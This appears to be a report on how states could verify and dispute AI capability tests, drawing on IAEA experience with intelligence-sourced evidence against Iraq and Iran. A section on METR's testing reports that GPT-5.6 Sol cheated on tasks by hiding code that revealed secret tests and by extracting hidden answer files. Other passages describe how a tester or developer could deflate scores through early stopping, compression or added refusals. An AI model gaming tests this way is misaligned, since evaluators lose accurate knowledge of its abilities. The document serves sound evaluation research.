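The IAEA may use information from intelligence services. Under Article VIII of its Statute, members should give it information that they judge helpful. In 1991 its secretariat told the board that it used information states had gathered through "national means", which includes spying. Such information is a very small part of what the agency receives, since governments send it around 700,000 entries on their nuclear material every year. Its staff assess the technical accuracy and credibility of outside information, and when they decide to pursue it, they go first to the state concerned.

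From 2012 this practice became part of a wider dispute over how the IAEA planned its inspections. The agency was planning them around each country as a whole, using everything it knew about that country, where it had once relied more on fixed rules for each type of nuclear plant. Russia in particular asked at board meetings whether information from third parties would bias the results, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014). The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* warned that some governments were using the debate to attack inspection powers that dated from the early 1990s. Outside government, Arms Control Law's *The 2013 IAEA Director General's Safeguards Implementation Report* (2014) argued that the agency had never explained how it authenticated intelligence or which of its staff were qualified to do so.

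Grigory Berdennikov set out the Russian position most fully in October 2014, in his *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. He feared that governments would plant false allegations and that intelligence services would use the IAEA to check their own reports. He wanted the secretariat to disclose the origin of any information it hadn't gathered itself and to defend it in open discussion at the board. He also wanted states to be able to answer publicly, and third parties to submit material only through official and open channels.

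These demands have quite different drawbacks. An intelligence service can't disclose the origin of its material if that would put an informant at risk, so a strict rule requiring disclosure would stop much of the material from arriving. Such a rule would also have made little difference in the Niger case, where Baute exposed the letters without finding out who had forged them, because he had copies and could ask Iraq and Niger about them. Letting the accused state answer specific allegations is much easier to justify, though it requires giving that state at least a gist of the evidence. Iran made the same complaint about the papers it called forgeries.

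In September 2014 the IAEA's members adopted a resolution by consensus that asked for continued reports and consultation but didn't settle the matter. In a later statement published by Iran Watch, Russia still complained that the agency had no clear rules for handling information from third countries.

### Which model, from where, and who ran it

A says B's model solved 68 of the 120 tasks. B and third states first need to know that A tested the model it names, and only then does it make sense to argue about how hard the tasks were or which settings A used. The score could be accurate but come from a different version of the model, or from a copy that someone else had trained further.

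If B's developer has published the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, the check is easy. Anyone can download the file and compute its hash, a short string of characters that changes if any number in the file changes. A publishes the hash of the file it tested, and B compares it with the hash of its own copy.

If A used the developer's online service, it never held the file. The developer may have changed the model behind the same product name, or sent some requests to a cheaper one. But the developer has its own records of A's requests, so B can confirm when the test took place and which version answered. Using the service also exposes A's held-out tasks to the developer.

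The hardest case is a leaked or stolen copy of a model. A won't want to say who supplied it, and B can deny that the file came from B's developer. To prevent this, the agreement could require every developer to deposit the hash of each finished model with a neutral body before any dispute. A could then prove a match without naming its source. This works only for an exact copy, because a version compressed to run on cheaper hardware has a different hash. If A trained the model further to draw out its best performance, it should keep the hash of the original and a record of the training so that someone else can repeat it.

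A should also name the people who ran the test and their employer. A contractor that sells a competing model has an interest in the result, much as the man who wanted 15,000 euros for the letters did. B can then check the records of the run for contradictions. A log dated before the tested version existed would be as damaging as the signature of a minister who had left office eleven years earlier. If a third state says it agrees with A, B should ask whether that state ran its own test on its own copy or only read A's report.

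Even complete and consistent records could be invented, including by another AI model. The remaining check is to rerun the same version of the model on the same task with the same tools. A model's answers vary between runs, so one failure proves little. But if a model solves a task half the time, the chance of ten failures in a row is only about one in a thousand.

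## Testing an AI model so that the result can be disputed on its merits

Suppose B accepts that A tested the right model and that A's records are genuine. The model still scored 68 of the 120 tasks in A's test and 49 in B's, so the two governments argue about how each side ran its test. A tester has to choose the wording of the instructions, the scaffold, the limit on how much text the model may produce, the number of tries at each task, which copy of the model to use, and how to treat attempts in which the model cheats. Each choice can change the score, and most have no obviously correct setting.

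B wants a low score and can get one without lying if its engineers stop trying early. Third states can begin to judge between the two percentages once they know the settings and how much each one usually affects the score.

### The US evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026 the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI has since been renamed, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives its new name and duties on the web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

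CAISI ran the model on cloud servers and tested it on nine benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held out. One was PortBench, which CAISI wrote and in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. The other was a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, though a few outside organisations may already have seen the puzzles.

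CAISI combined such results into one score per model using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ)). CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks and giving each of the five fields equal weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5, from the American company OpenAI, scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

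On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own published results put it level with American models that were only about two months old. The scores on individual benchmarks, as CAISI measured them, explain much of the difference:

| Benchmark | Task | Published? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
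| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | No | 44% | 41% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Solve abstract puzzles | No | 46% | No score | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Break into practice systems | Yes | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real software | Yes | 74% | 73% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Answer expert science questions | Yes | 74% | 74% | 79% |
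| GPQA-Diamond | Answer multiple-choice science questions | Yes | 90% | 87% | 96% |

On three published maths benchmarks, DeepSeek was within three points of GPT-5.5. These scores are weak evidence that DeepSeek trained its model on the published tests. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, did about as badly as DeepSeek on PortBench and about as well on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek also trailed far behind on the hacking tasks, although these are also public. The narrow gaps are mostly on questions with short answers, and two of the three wide ones are on long, multi-step tasks. CAISI found a similar pattern in late 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, which scored 84% to GPT-5's 87% on GPQA but 40% to GPT-5's 74% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks.

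The single ability figure does not show this pattern. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 999 points, well above DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek beat it on FrontierScience and on all three maths benchmarks. An agreement that limited hacking ability would need a separate figure for hacking. DeepSeek's 32% is also a poor basis for an accusation, because CAISI ran only some of the 285 hacking tasks and estimated the full score statistically. An estimate may be enough to compare national progress, but a tester accusing a state of a breach should run every task.

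CAISI took several precautions that a tester in a real dispute could copy. It said it had fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. Outsiders have only its word for this, which publishing the list before the test would have settled. CAISI also used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA, which is good evidence that it had installed the model correctly. But GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions and needs no scaffold, so the matching score is little evidence that the generic scaffold CAISI used for every model got the best out of DeepSeek on PortBench. The chart that CAISI set beside DeepSeek's own results also showed only those of CAISI's benchmarks on which DeepSeek lagged.

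The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that the centre probably has a political agenda. It cited an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis in which the gap between Chinese and American models had stayed roughly constant, while CAISI's chart showed it widening. The two differ on the trend, but a steady gap could still be eight months long. The suspicion about motive has some basis. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates". The centre's current duties include assessing "adversary" systems and working for American dominance of international standards. In October 2026 the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency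 officials to move to White House*.

In this case, though, the United States had an interest in a low score for the Chinese model, while DeepSeek, which has a product to sell, wanted a high one. Under an agreed limit, the United States would instead have reason to seek the highest possible score, and DeepSeek would have reason to say that its marketing had overstated the model's abilities. Results that a company published before it faced any accusation would therefore be useful evidence against its later claim that the model is weak.

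### Prompts, copies and refusals

In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's overall ability matched that of an American model released six months earlier, and that its hacking ability matched that of one released four months earlier. Z.ai had claimed that the model ranked between two newer American models.

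For the maths benchmarks, CAISI used a short prompt supplied by Z.ai that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence figure, and contains no mathematics. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. On A's 120-task test, where the model is over the limit by eight tasks, a change of five to ten percentage points would be six to twelve tasks. Z.ai published the prompt because it wanted high scores. A company facing a limit would have no such reason to publish one, and a foreign tester might never find the wording that produces the highest scores.

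CAISI tested a compressed version of the model, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of the original's 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. It then reproduced Z.ai's own results on two benchmarks to check that compression had not noticeably weakened the model. B could truthfully report a low score from a heavily compressed copy without mentioning the compression, so both A's and B's results should include a check like this.

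Refusals can lower a score too, because a model that declines a hacking task fails it even if it could have done the work. CAISI obtained versions of the American models with the outer safety filters switched off for its capability tests. GLM-5.2 had no such filters when CAISI ran it, and it never refused in a separate test of ten exploit-writing tasks. But CAISI did not remove the refusals that developers train into the models. A tester can remove those from a downloaded model. If A has to use B's online service, A can't remove trained refusals or switch off filters, and B could lower the score by making the service refuse more often.

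### The same model under two scaffolds

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles in the DeepSeek evaluation, also runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of unfamiliar two-dimensional games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. It scores higher the fewer moves it needs compared with people.

In July 2026 OpenAI disputed the scaffold behind these scores after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. Its engineers reviewed the model's games and found two causes of the low score, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also began deleting the oldest part of the conversation once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with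 a summary, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI could make this argument because some of the games were public and it could read the records of play. It named the settings, changed them and measured the effect. Others could repeat the experiment. B could not do any of this with a secret test.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two scaffolds. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. Its best score was 99.9%, at a lower cost, with a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features for keeping the reasoning and shortening the conversation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Those two scores came from different levels of reasoning effort. At the maximum level, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored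 96.7% with the second scaffold.

ARC Prize now reports both figures. It says the standard scaffold allows a fair comparison of models from different companies, while the other shows what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. An agreement about what a model can do should count the higher figure, since anyone who wants to misuse a model will pick the scaffold that works best. But there has to be a limit on how much the scaffold helps. ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own programs while playing, and described those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

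Reports that leave out the scaffold mislead readers who have no other information. Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different scaffolds. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that the site had made the same comparison. Journalists who follow AI missed this difference, and a parliament voting on sanctions could miss it too.

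### Scoring a model that cheats

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures ability in hours. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different answers from the same set of runs, depending on what it did with attempts in which the model had cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
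|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR trusted none of the three values. Based on other test results and the general trend, it did not think the model was far ahead of its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that 11.3 hours would put the model about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. If an agreement set the limit at 24 hours, the model would be within the limit under METR's usual rule but over it under the other two.

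METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test software or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its draft submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A failing mark makes sense if the test measures programming. In a test of hacking ability, getting at a hidden file may be the very skill that the agreement limits. But the tester may also have left the file where any program could read it, and then reading it shows very little about the model's ability. Someone has to read the record of the test to tell whether the model needed skill to reach the file.

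Automated searches can find the records worth reading, and CAISI built a tool to look for cheating in its old test records. NIST says in a research post that scoring has to capture what the evaluator meant to measure. METR thinks that prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the wording of the task matters too. A vague rule can lead to more cheating, which the tester can then treat however suits the case. Fixing the loophole and running the task again would be fairer.

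METR also needed approval from OpenAI, whose model it was testing, before it could publish the post. METR says the review concerned confidential details and changed no conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information. A neutral tester in a dispute between states would need a contract that does not let the tested party block its conclusions.

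### Faulty tasks

Even careful testers write bad tasks. SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark that CAISI used, has 500 problems from real projects. OpenAI compiled it in 2024 and had three engineers review each problem. It later audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) concluded that 59.4% of them were faulty. In one, the automatic check required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so correct repairs failed. OpenAI also found that models from three companies, including its own, could recite parts of the official solutions. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

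OpenAI then audited the coding benchmark it had recommended. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a panel of engineers found 249, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

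Both of these benchmarks were open to inspection. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is closer to A's secret test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the problems as unpublished. Expert mathematicians had written and checked them, but in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, fixed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI deserves credit for finding these mistakes itself, but a government that has just accused a rival has much less reason to reopen its own test.

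Such faults can raise a score as well as lower it. The engineers who examined SWE-bench Pro thought 9.4% of its tasks had checks so weak that incomplete work could pass. The same share of A's 120 tasks would be about 11. If the model had passed all 11 with incomplete work, its correct score would be 57, which is under the limit. But B also takes a risk by asking for an audit. If ten of the model's 52 failures were correct answers that the scoring program had rejected, the score would rise to 78.

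Each side will therefore want to audit the results that hurt it. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that a model often failed, which are a poor place to find checks that are too lenient. A joint audit of A's test should sample both successes and failures.

### Luck and repeated attempts

A's 120 tasks are a sample of all tasks of that type, and another 120 would have given a slightly different score. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.567 and n = 120, the margin is 8.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 66%, which includes the 50% limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would solve 68 or more tasks about one time in twelve.

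If A had run 480 tasks and the model had solved the same share, the interval would be about 52–61%, all of it over the limit. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the margin of error. The formula treats the tasks as independent. If A wrote 12 versions of each of ten weaknesses, its 120 tasks contain much less information than 120 independent tasks would.

Luck could easily explain A's margin over the limit, but it is a poor explanation of the gap between A and B. If both tests were equally hard and both sides had drawn out the same ability from the model, results at least as far apart as 68 and 49 would occur only about once in a hundred times. The two sides should look for a real difference in their tasks or scaffolds.

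The agreement could require that the whole interval lie above 50% before anyone announces a breach. A would then need at least 71 successes out of 120, or 262 out of 480. This protects an innocent state, but a small test would often miss a guilty one. A model whose true rate is 56.7% would reach 71 out of 120 only about a third of the time, but would reach 262 out of 480 about five times in six. A tester who wants both fairness and a good chance of catching a breach has to run more tasks.

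The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model solves a task in 10% of its attempts, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so it solves the task at least once 65% of the time. Suppose the model always solves 40 of the 120 tasks, solves another 60 in 10% of attempts, and never solves the remaining 20. With one attempt per task, its expected score is 46, well under the limit. With ten attempts per task, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, its expected score is 79, so two testers could get very different scores without either making a mistake or hiding anything.

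The right count depends on the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. An attacker who can try a thousand times without anyone noticing needs to succeed only once. If the first failure sets off an alarm, the score for a single attempt is a better guide.

### What to agree before the first test

Once the scores are out, both governments know which settings favour them. They would have to settle at least these points while neither knows the result:

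- Whose scaffold counts. Each side could submit one and the higher score could stand. To catch a scaffold with the solutions written into it, the tester can also run it with a much weaker model, which ought to do badly.
- Which prompts and settings to use. Those that the developer gives its paying customers are a good start, because a company wants its customers to get good results.
- How much text or money the model may use on each attempt, how many attempts it gets, and whether the score is the average or the share of tasks it solves at least once.
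- Which copy of the model to test, with its hash, and whether the safety filters are off. Anyone who tests a compressed copy should first show that it matches the original on several benchmarks.
- What counts as cheating, who reads the records, and when the tester must repair a task and run it again.
- How many tasks the test has, and whether the score alone or the whole interval must be over the limit.
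- Who may challenge a task as faulty, by what deadline, and what happens to the score if the challenge succeeds.

Each side also needs to publish these settings with its score, or third states can't tell whether it kept to them. Most of the settings reveal nothing about the tasks.

Scaffolds keep improving, so the agreement also needs a way to update the list. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games almost tripled when OpenAI changed two settings without changing the model. A model could likewise be under the limit in spring and over it in autumn with the same weights. If B's developer has already published those weights, it can't withdraw them. The agreement has to state whether B is then in breach, and B could reasonably insist that a new scaffold apply only to models released after it.

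## Putting the evidence to the accused: Iran and the IAEA, 2005–2015

State B can argue about scaffolds and faulty tasks only if State A lets it see some of the test. The IAEA spent ten years on a similar problem with Iran. The agency had documents that seemed to describe work on a nuclear warhead and wanted Iran to explain them, but the governments that had supplied the documents would not let it give Iran copies.

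### The alleged studies documents

In 2005 the IAEA learned, from a member state it did not name, of documents about work that Iran had supposedly done, mostly in 2002 and 2003. The work concerned "green salt" (a uranium compound that can be turned into gas for enrichment or into metal), high explosives, and refitting the nose of the Shahab 3 missile for a new payload. The IAEA called this work the "alleged studies", and its wider questions the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's nuclear programme. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011), the file ran to over a thousand pages and consisted of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings.

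The account of where the papers came from changed. A senior IAEA official, speaking anonymously to Gareth Porter for Common Dreams (2009), said that the Americans had first described them as the contents of an Iranian participant's laptop and had later backed away from that description. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, suggested instead that the wife of an Iranian recruited by German intelligence had smuggled them out on electronic media. The change is weak evidence of forgery, because an intelligence service may have good reasons to mislead people about a source. But it left outsiders with no reliable account of who had held the papers before the IAEA saw them.

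### The promise of access

In August 2007 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a work plan for settling their disputes, and the IAEA attached the plan to its report that month. The plan listed six older questions, such as the purpose of some plutonium experiments, to be settled one after another. ElBaradei welcomed it in *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board of Governors* as the first plan in which Iran had agreed to address every outstanding issue by set dates. By February 2008 the IAEA considered all six questions settled.

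A separate part of the plan, only a few lines long, covered the alleged studies. The IAEA undertook to give Iran "access to the documentation it has in its possession". Iran, which called the allegations baseless, undertook to give its assessment "upon receiving all related documents". An official who reads a paper in a supervised room has had access to it, but few people would say he has received it. The IAEA could therefore believe it had kept its word by showing Iran the papers, while Iran could accuse it of breaking the plan. The access the IAEA had promised also depended on the suppliers' consent.

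The plan contained another promise that was hard to keep. The IAEA confirmed that no other issues remained about Iran's past nuclear work, and agreed to ask no more questions once it had given Iran the ones it had. When another batch of documents arrived in early 2008, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, accused the United States of starting an "endless process". His complaint was reasonable, because an accused state needs to know when the list of charges is complete, but an inspectorate can't promise to ignore evidence it doesn't yet have. The two sides could have avoided this dispute by agreeing beforehand what kind of new evidence would justify reopening the list.

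### What Iran saw in 2008

At a briefing in February 2008, Olli Heinonen, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, showed the member states a chart of the supposed weapons project. The IAEA's secretariat also presented an analysis of the missile's new payload, done with experts from countries that had not supplied the documents. They compared possible payloads with details in the documents, such as the payload's size and a sketch of a test with a 400-metre shaft. They ruled out every non-nuclear payload that might be meant to explode in the air, including chemical weapons.

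Between February and May the IAEA put the material to Iran. Soltanieh told the Board in June that Iranian experts saw 86 pages as projected slides, took notes and reviewed them in three days (Iran Watch, *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, 2008). He said they also received a list of the documents, but when they asked for copies, the IAEA told them that the United States had not given permission.

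ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, confirmed that the IAEA itself had received much of the information only in electronic form and that the suppliers had not authorised it to give Iran copies. He did not name the suppliers or explain their refusal. It is unclear how much of the file Iran saw. Soltanieh complained that the IAEA had shown only 86 pages, but he also reported Heinonen's assurance that Iran had seen everything. If the file already contained the thousand pages that the IAEA first reported in 2011, 86 pages was less than a tenth of it, but some of the thousand may have arrived later.

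Iran did not get some of the most important pages. Making green salt is ordinary nuclear chemistry, and many countries design missiles, so the case against Iran needed a link between the two to show that the uranium was for the missile's payload. Iran later cited a written IAEA statement of 13 May 2008 that the agency had given Iran no document showing an administrative link between the green salt project and the other work. ElBaradei told the Board that it would clearly help to release papers that were not sensitive for proliferation, including those that supposedly showed the links. The risk of spreading bomb designs therefore can't explain why Iran didn't get those papers, though the need to protect a source might.

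### The 117-page reply

Iran answered in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment that called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated". It accepted that some names of people, places and organisations were correct but dismissed the material on the warhead's firing system as "an animation game". At a meeting in Tehran that month, Iranian officials agreed that the information on the payload, if true, would amount to a nuclear weapons programme. Unlike Iraq, which had admitted buying the aluminium tubes and disputed only their purpose, Iran barely disputed what the papers on the payload meant, so almost everything depended on whether they were genuine.

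In his 22 September *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* (2008), ElBaradei then called on the governments that had supplied the documents to let the IAEA share them with Iran. He also asked Iran to state which parts were correct, which were false and which described non-nuclear work.

Six days later, Iran set out its case in a note that the IAEA circulated (in Russian, *Сообщение от 28 сентября 2008 года, полученное от Постоянного представительства*, 2008). Iran argued that the United States had no originals, and that the papers had no classification marks and did not look like genuine Iranian documents. It added that the correct names proved nothing, because a competent forger would use real ones. Iran also complained that the IAEA criticised its concern with form while raising the same kind of objection itself. In August the agency had asked why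 a page Iran supplied looked folded and used different typefaces, and had requested the originals.

Iran was right that correct names are weak evidence, since a forger could find many of them in public sources. The missing classification marks would have been easy to investigate. An unnamed senior IAEA official conceded to IPS, the news agency for which Porter wrote, that the marks were absent, but said this was "not a killer argument" because the suppliers might have removed them. He also said the IAEA didn't know whether the original letters had been marked. A supplier could have told the IAEA this without revealing its source.

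### Porter's case for forgery

Porter made the most detailed public case that the documents were forgeries. His best evidence was a May 2003 letter from an engineering firm to Kimia Maadan, the company supposedly responsible for green salt. The copy in the IAEA's file had handwritten notes naming people who appeared elsewhere in the documents. Iran produced the original letter, which had no notes. Porter concluded that a forger had added them.

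The IAEA concluded the opposite, that the original proved "a direct link between the relevant documentation and Iran". The senior official suggested to Porter that Iran might have whited out the notes, or that the sender had kept a second original on which someone wrote them. Porter replied that the IAEA could have asked the engineering firm. Both men had a point. Whoever assembled the file had obtained a private Iranian business letter, which is hard to do from public sources alone, but the letter's authenticity does not show who wrote the notes in its margins.

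Porter also relied on technical flaws in the documents. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, ran computer simulations of the missile designs and found that none would have worked. The IAEA eventually judged the green salt process to be poor, and worse than the one Iran's declared nuclear programme already had. These flaws are consistent with forgery, because a government inventing a weapons file would not want it to contain a working design, but also with a small secret project that couldn't use the civilian programme's best engineers.

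The claim that several sources agreed worried some people inside the agency. The senior official told Porter that one intelligence service might have obtained the material and shared it with others, just as several governments had relied on the same Niger letters. In September 2009 an American official defended the file by saying that the IAEA had accepted it as credible, according to Reuters' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*. The agency's acceptance added little support, since the United States had supplied most of the file.

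Iran also disputed a document on high explosives that came from a different source in 2008, objecting that it contained no Persian, only a few English words and three hand-drawn diagrams. The document described setting off a hemisphere of explosive evenly over its whole surface, a method for compressing the core of a bomb. In IPS's *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery*, Porter argued that an intelligence service could have built the story around Vyacheslav Danilenko, a Ukrainian specialist in making tiny diamonds with explosives who had lectured in Iran. Danilenko's publications included a method of monitoring explosions and a sketch of a steel chamber. According to Porter, the IAEA learned of a similar chamber at Parchin, a military site near Tehran, from the same government that had supplied the document. Robert Kelley, a nuclear weapons expert who had led IAEA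 teams in Iraq, thought that the experiments didn't need such a chamber and that Danilenko was still designing it when Iran had supposedly installed it.

The criticism of the chamber is stronger than the claim that Israel forged the document. Porter had circumstantial evidence for an Israeli origin, including a remark by David Albright, the head of the Washington research group, that one such document had "probably" come from Israel. But Israel could have supplied a genuine document. The IAEA later obtained satellite pictures that supported the presence of a large cylindrical object at Parchin in the summer of 2000, though they couldn't show what it was for.

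### The annex of November 2011

The agency's safeguards department wanted to publish its analysis, but ElBaradei and the external relations department resisted. ElBaradei later wrote of the American documents that "No one knew if any of this was real." His successor, Yukiya Amano, published the analysis in November 2011 as an annex to a regular report. According to Porter, whose only source was an anonymous former official, Amano had promised this to Washington in return for its support for his candidacy.

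The annex gave third states their fullest account of the case, arranged under 12 headings from management to missile integration. It said that Iran had run a structured weapons programme until the end of 2003 and that some work might be continuing. The IAEA called its information "overall, credible" and gave several reasons:

- The file was long and technically complex, and contained the routine letters that a working project produces.
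- More than ten member states had supplied information, including travel and financial records, and much of it matched the original file.
- The agency had gathered some evidence itself, from satellite pictures, publications and interviews with people involved.
- Iran had confirmed some details. In 2008 it told the IAEA that it had developed fast detonators, though for civilian and conventional military uses.
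- The dimensions of the explosive system matched those of the payload in the missile studies.

The IAEA had also questioned the member state that supplied the file about its forensic tests and sources. When Iran pointed out that electronic files are easy to manipulate, the agency replied that so much consistent and complex material was unlikely to be a forgery.

This is a good argument against the idea that someone invented the entire file, but a much weaker defence of any particular page. A forger who obtained 950 genuine pages on missiles and conventional explosives could add 50 false ones linking them to a bomb, and the whole file would still be long, complex and full of correct names. The dispute over the letter to Kimia Maadan was of this kind. Readers of the annex could not run the test themselves, because the IAEA usually attributed information to "a Member State" and did not print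 the documents. They also could not tell how many of the ten or more governments had gathered their information independently.

### The graph of 2012

In November 2012 the Associated Press published a graph from officials of a country critical of Iran, who said it was an Iranian calculation of a nuclear explosion. One curve showed the explosion's power and the other the energy released so far. Energy is power added up over time, so the area under the power curve must equal the total energy. Within days, the physicists Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress pointed out that the curves disagreed by an enormous factor. They thought the graph was either careless work or a crude hoax.

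The leaked graph had the wrong units, but either a forger or a scientist preparing a slide could have made that mistake, so it didn't settle who had drawn the graph. In 2011 the IAEA had already reported claims by two member states that Iran had modelled nuclear explosions in 2008 and 2009. It later concluded that Iran had done such modelling, but called the calculations incomplete and fragmented. Since the agency did not publish them, outsiders couldn't tell how far it had relied on this graph. The leak did show that publishing evidence can expose errors, because physicists with no access to secrets found a serious one in a single page. They never had the chance to examine the rest of the file.

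### The road map and the final assessment

From January 2012 to May 2013 the IAEA and Iran held ten rounds of talks on how to resolve these questions, without result. In early 2014 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, still refused to accept accusations based on "a piece of torn paper", DefenceTalk reported. He wanted the supplier to produce the genuine document and explain it before Iran would discuss the allegations, although Iran had just agreed to discuss one of them, its need for fast detonators. In December 2014 Iran told the IAEA that the documents were "full of mistakes" and contained fake names whose pronunciation pointed to one member state as the forger, according to Reuters (2014).

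Progress came when Iran stood to gain relief from sanctions, which a nuclear deal with six powers offered on 14 July 2015. On the same day Iran and the IAEA signed a road map for settling questions about the possible military dimensions of Iran's nuclear programme by the end of the year. Iran would submit written explanations by 15 August, the IAEA would reply with questions, and experts would meet in Tehran. The published text did not mention giving Iran copies of the documents.

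The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) gives the results. Iran confirmed much of what the agency knew about the organisations involved but denied that they had formed a weapons programme. It showed inspectors videos of three workshops named in the alleged studies documents and let them visit the two that still operated, which the inspectors found matched the descriptions. The match was good evidence that whoever wrote the documents knew about real Iranian workshops, but it did not prove that anyone had made warhead parts there.

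Some of the evidence against Iran weakened. The IAEA downgraded one indicator of work on a neutron source, which starts the chain reaction in a bomb. It also decided that an apparent shortfall of several kilograms of uranium metal was within the normal uncertainty of its measurements. At Parchin, inspectors found no chamber in the building, but Iran had demolished nearby structures and scraped the ground after the IAEA first asked to visit in 2012. The agency said this had seriously undermined its ability to conduct verification there. The IAEA's samples did not support Iran's claim that it had stored chemicals for explosives at the site.

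The IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued later. The work had not gone beyond studying feasibility and acquiring some of the necessary skills. The agency found no credible signs of such work after 2009, and no sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it.

On 15 December 2015 the Board adopted a resolution, the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), that noted the assessment and closed the Board's consideration of the matter. The Board did not endorse the conclusion or ask Iran to admit anything. It agreed to end its 12 earlier resolutions on Iran once inspectors had verified certain steps under the nuclear deal. Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, called the absence of diverted material the most important point, according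 to Tasnim's *IAEA Report Affirms No Diversion of Nuclear Material in Iran* (2015). Iran then submitted its own assessment, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Dated 7 January 2016 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2016). The matter stayed closed until Israel took an archive of nuclear papers from Tehran in 2018.

### What copies would have changed

If the suppliers had let Iran take the whole file home in 2008, its officials could have looked for each letter in their registers, checked whether the named engineers existed and given the missile drawings to specialists. They could also have examined the electronic files for signs of when and with what software they were made. Such a search can produce a definite result. Iran found the original of the Kimia Maadan letter, and inspectors could see that it lacked the notes.

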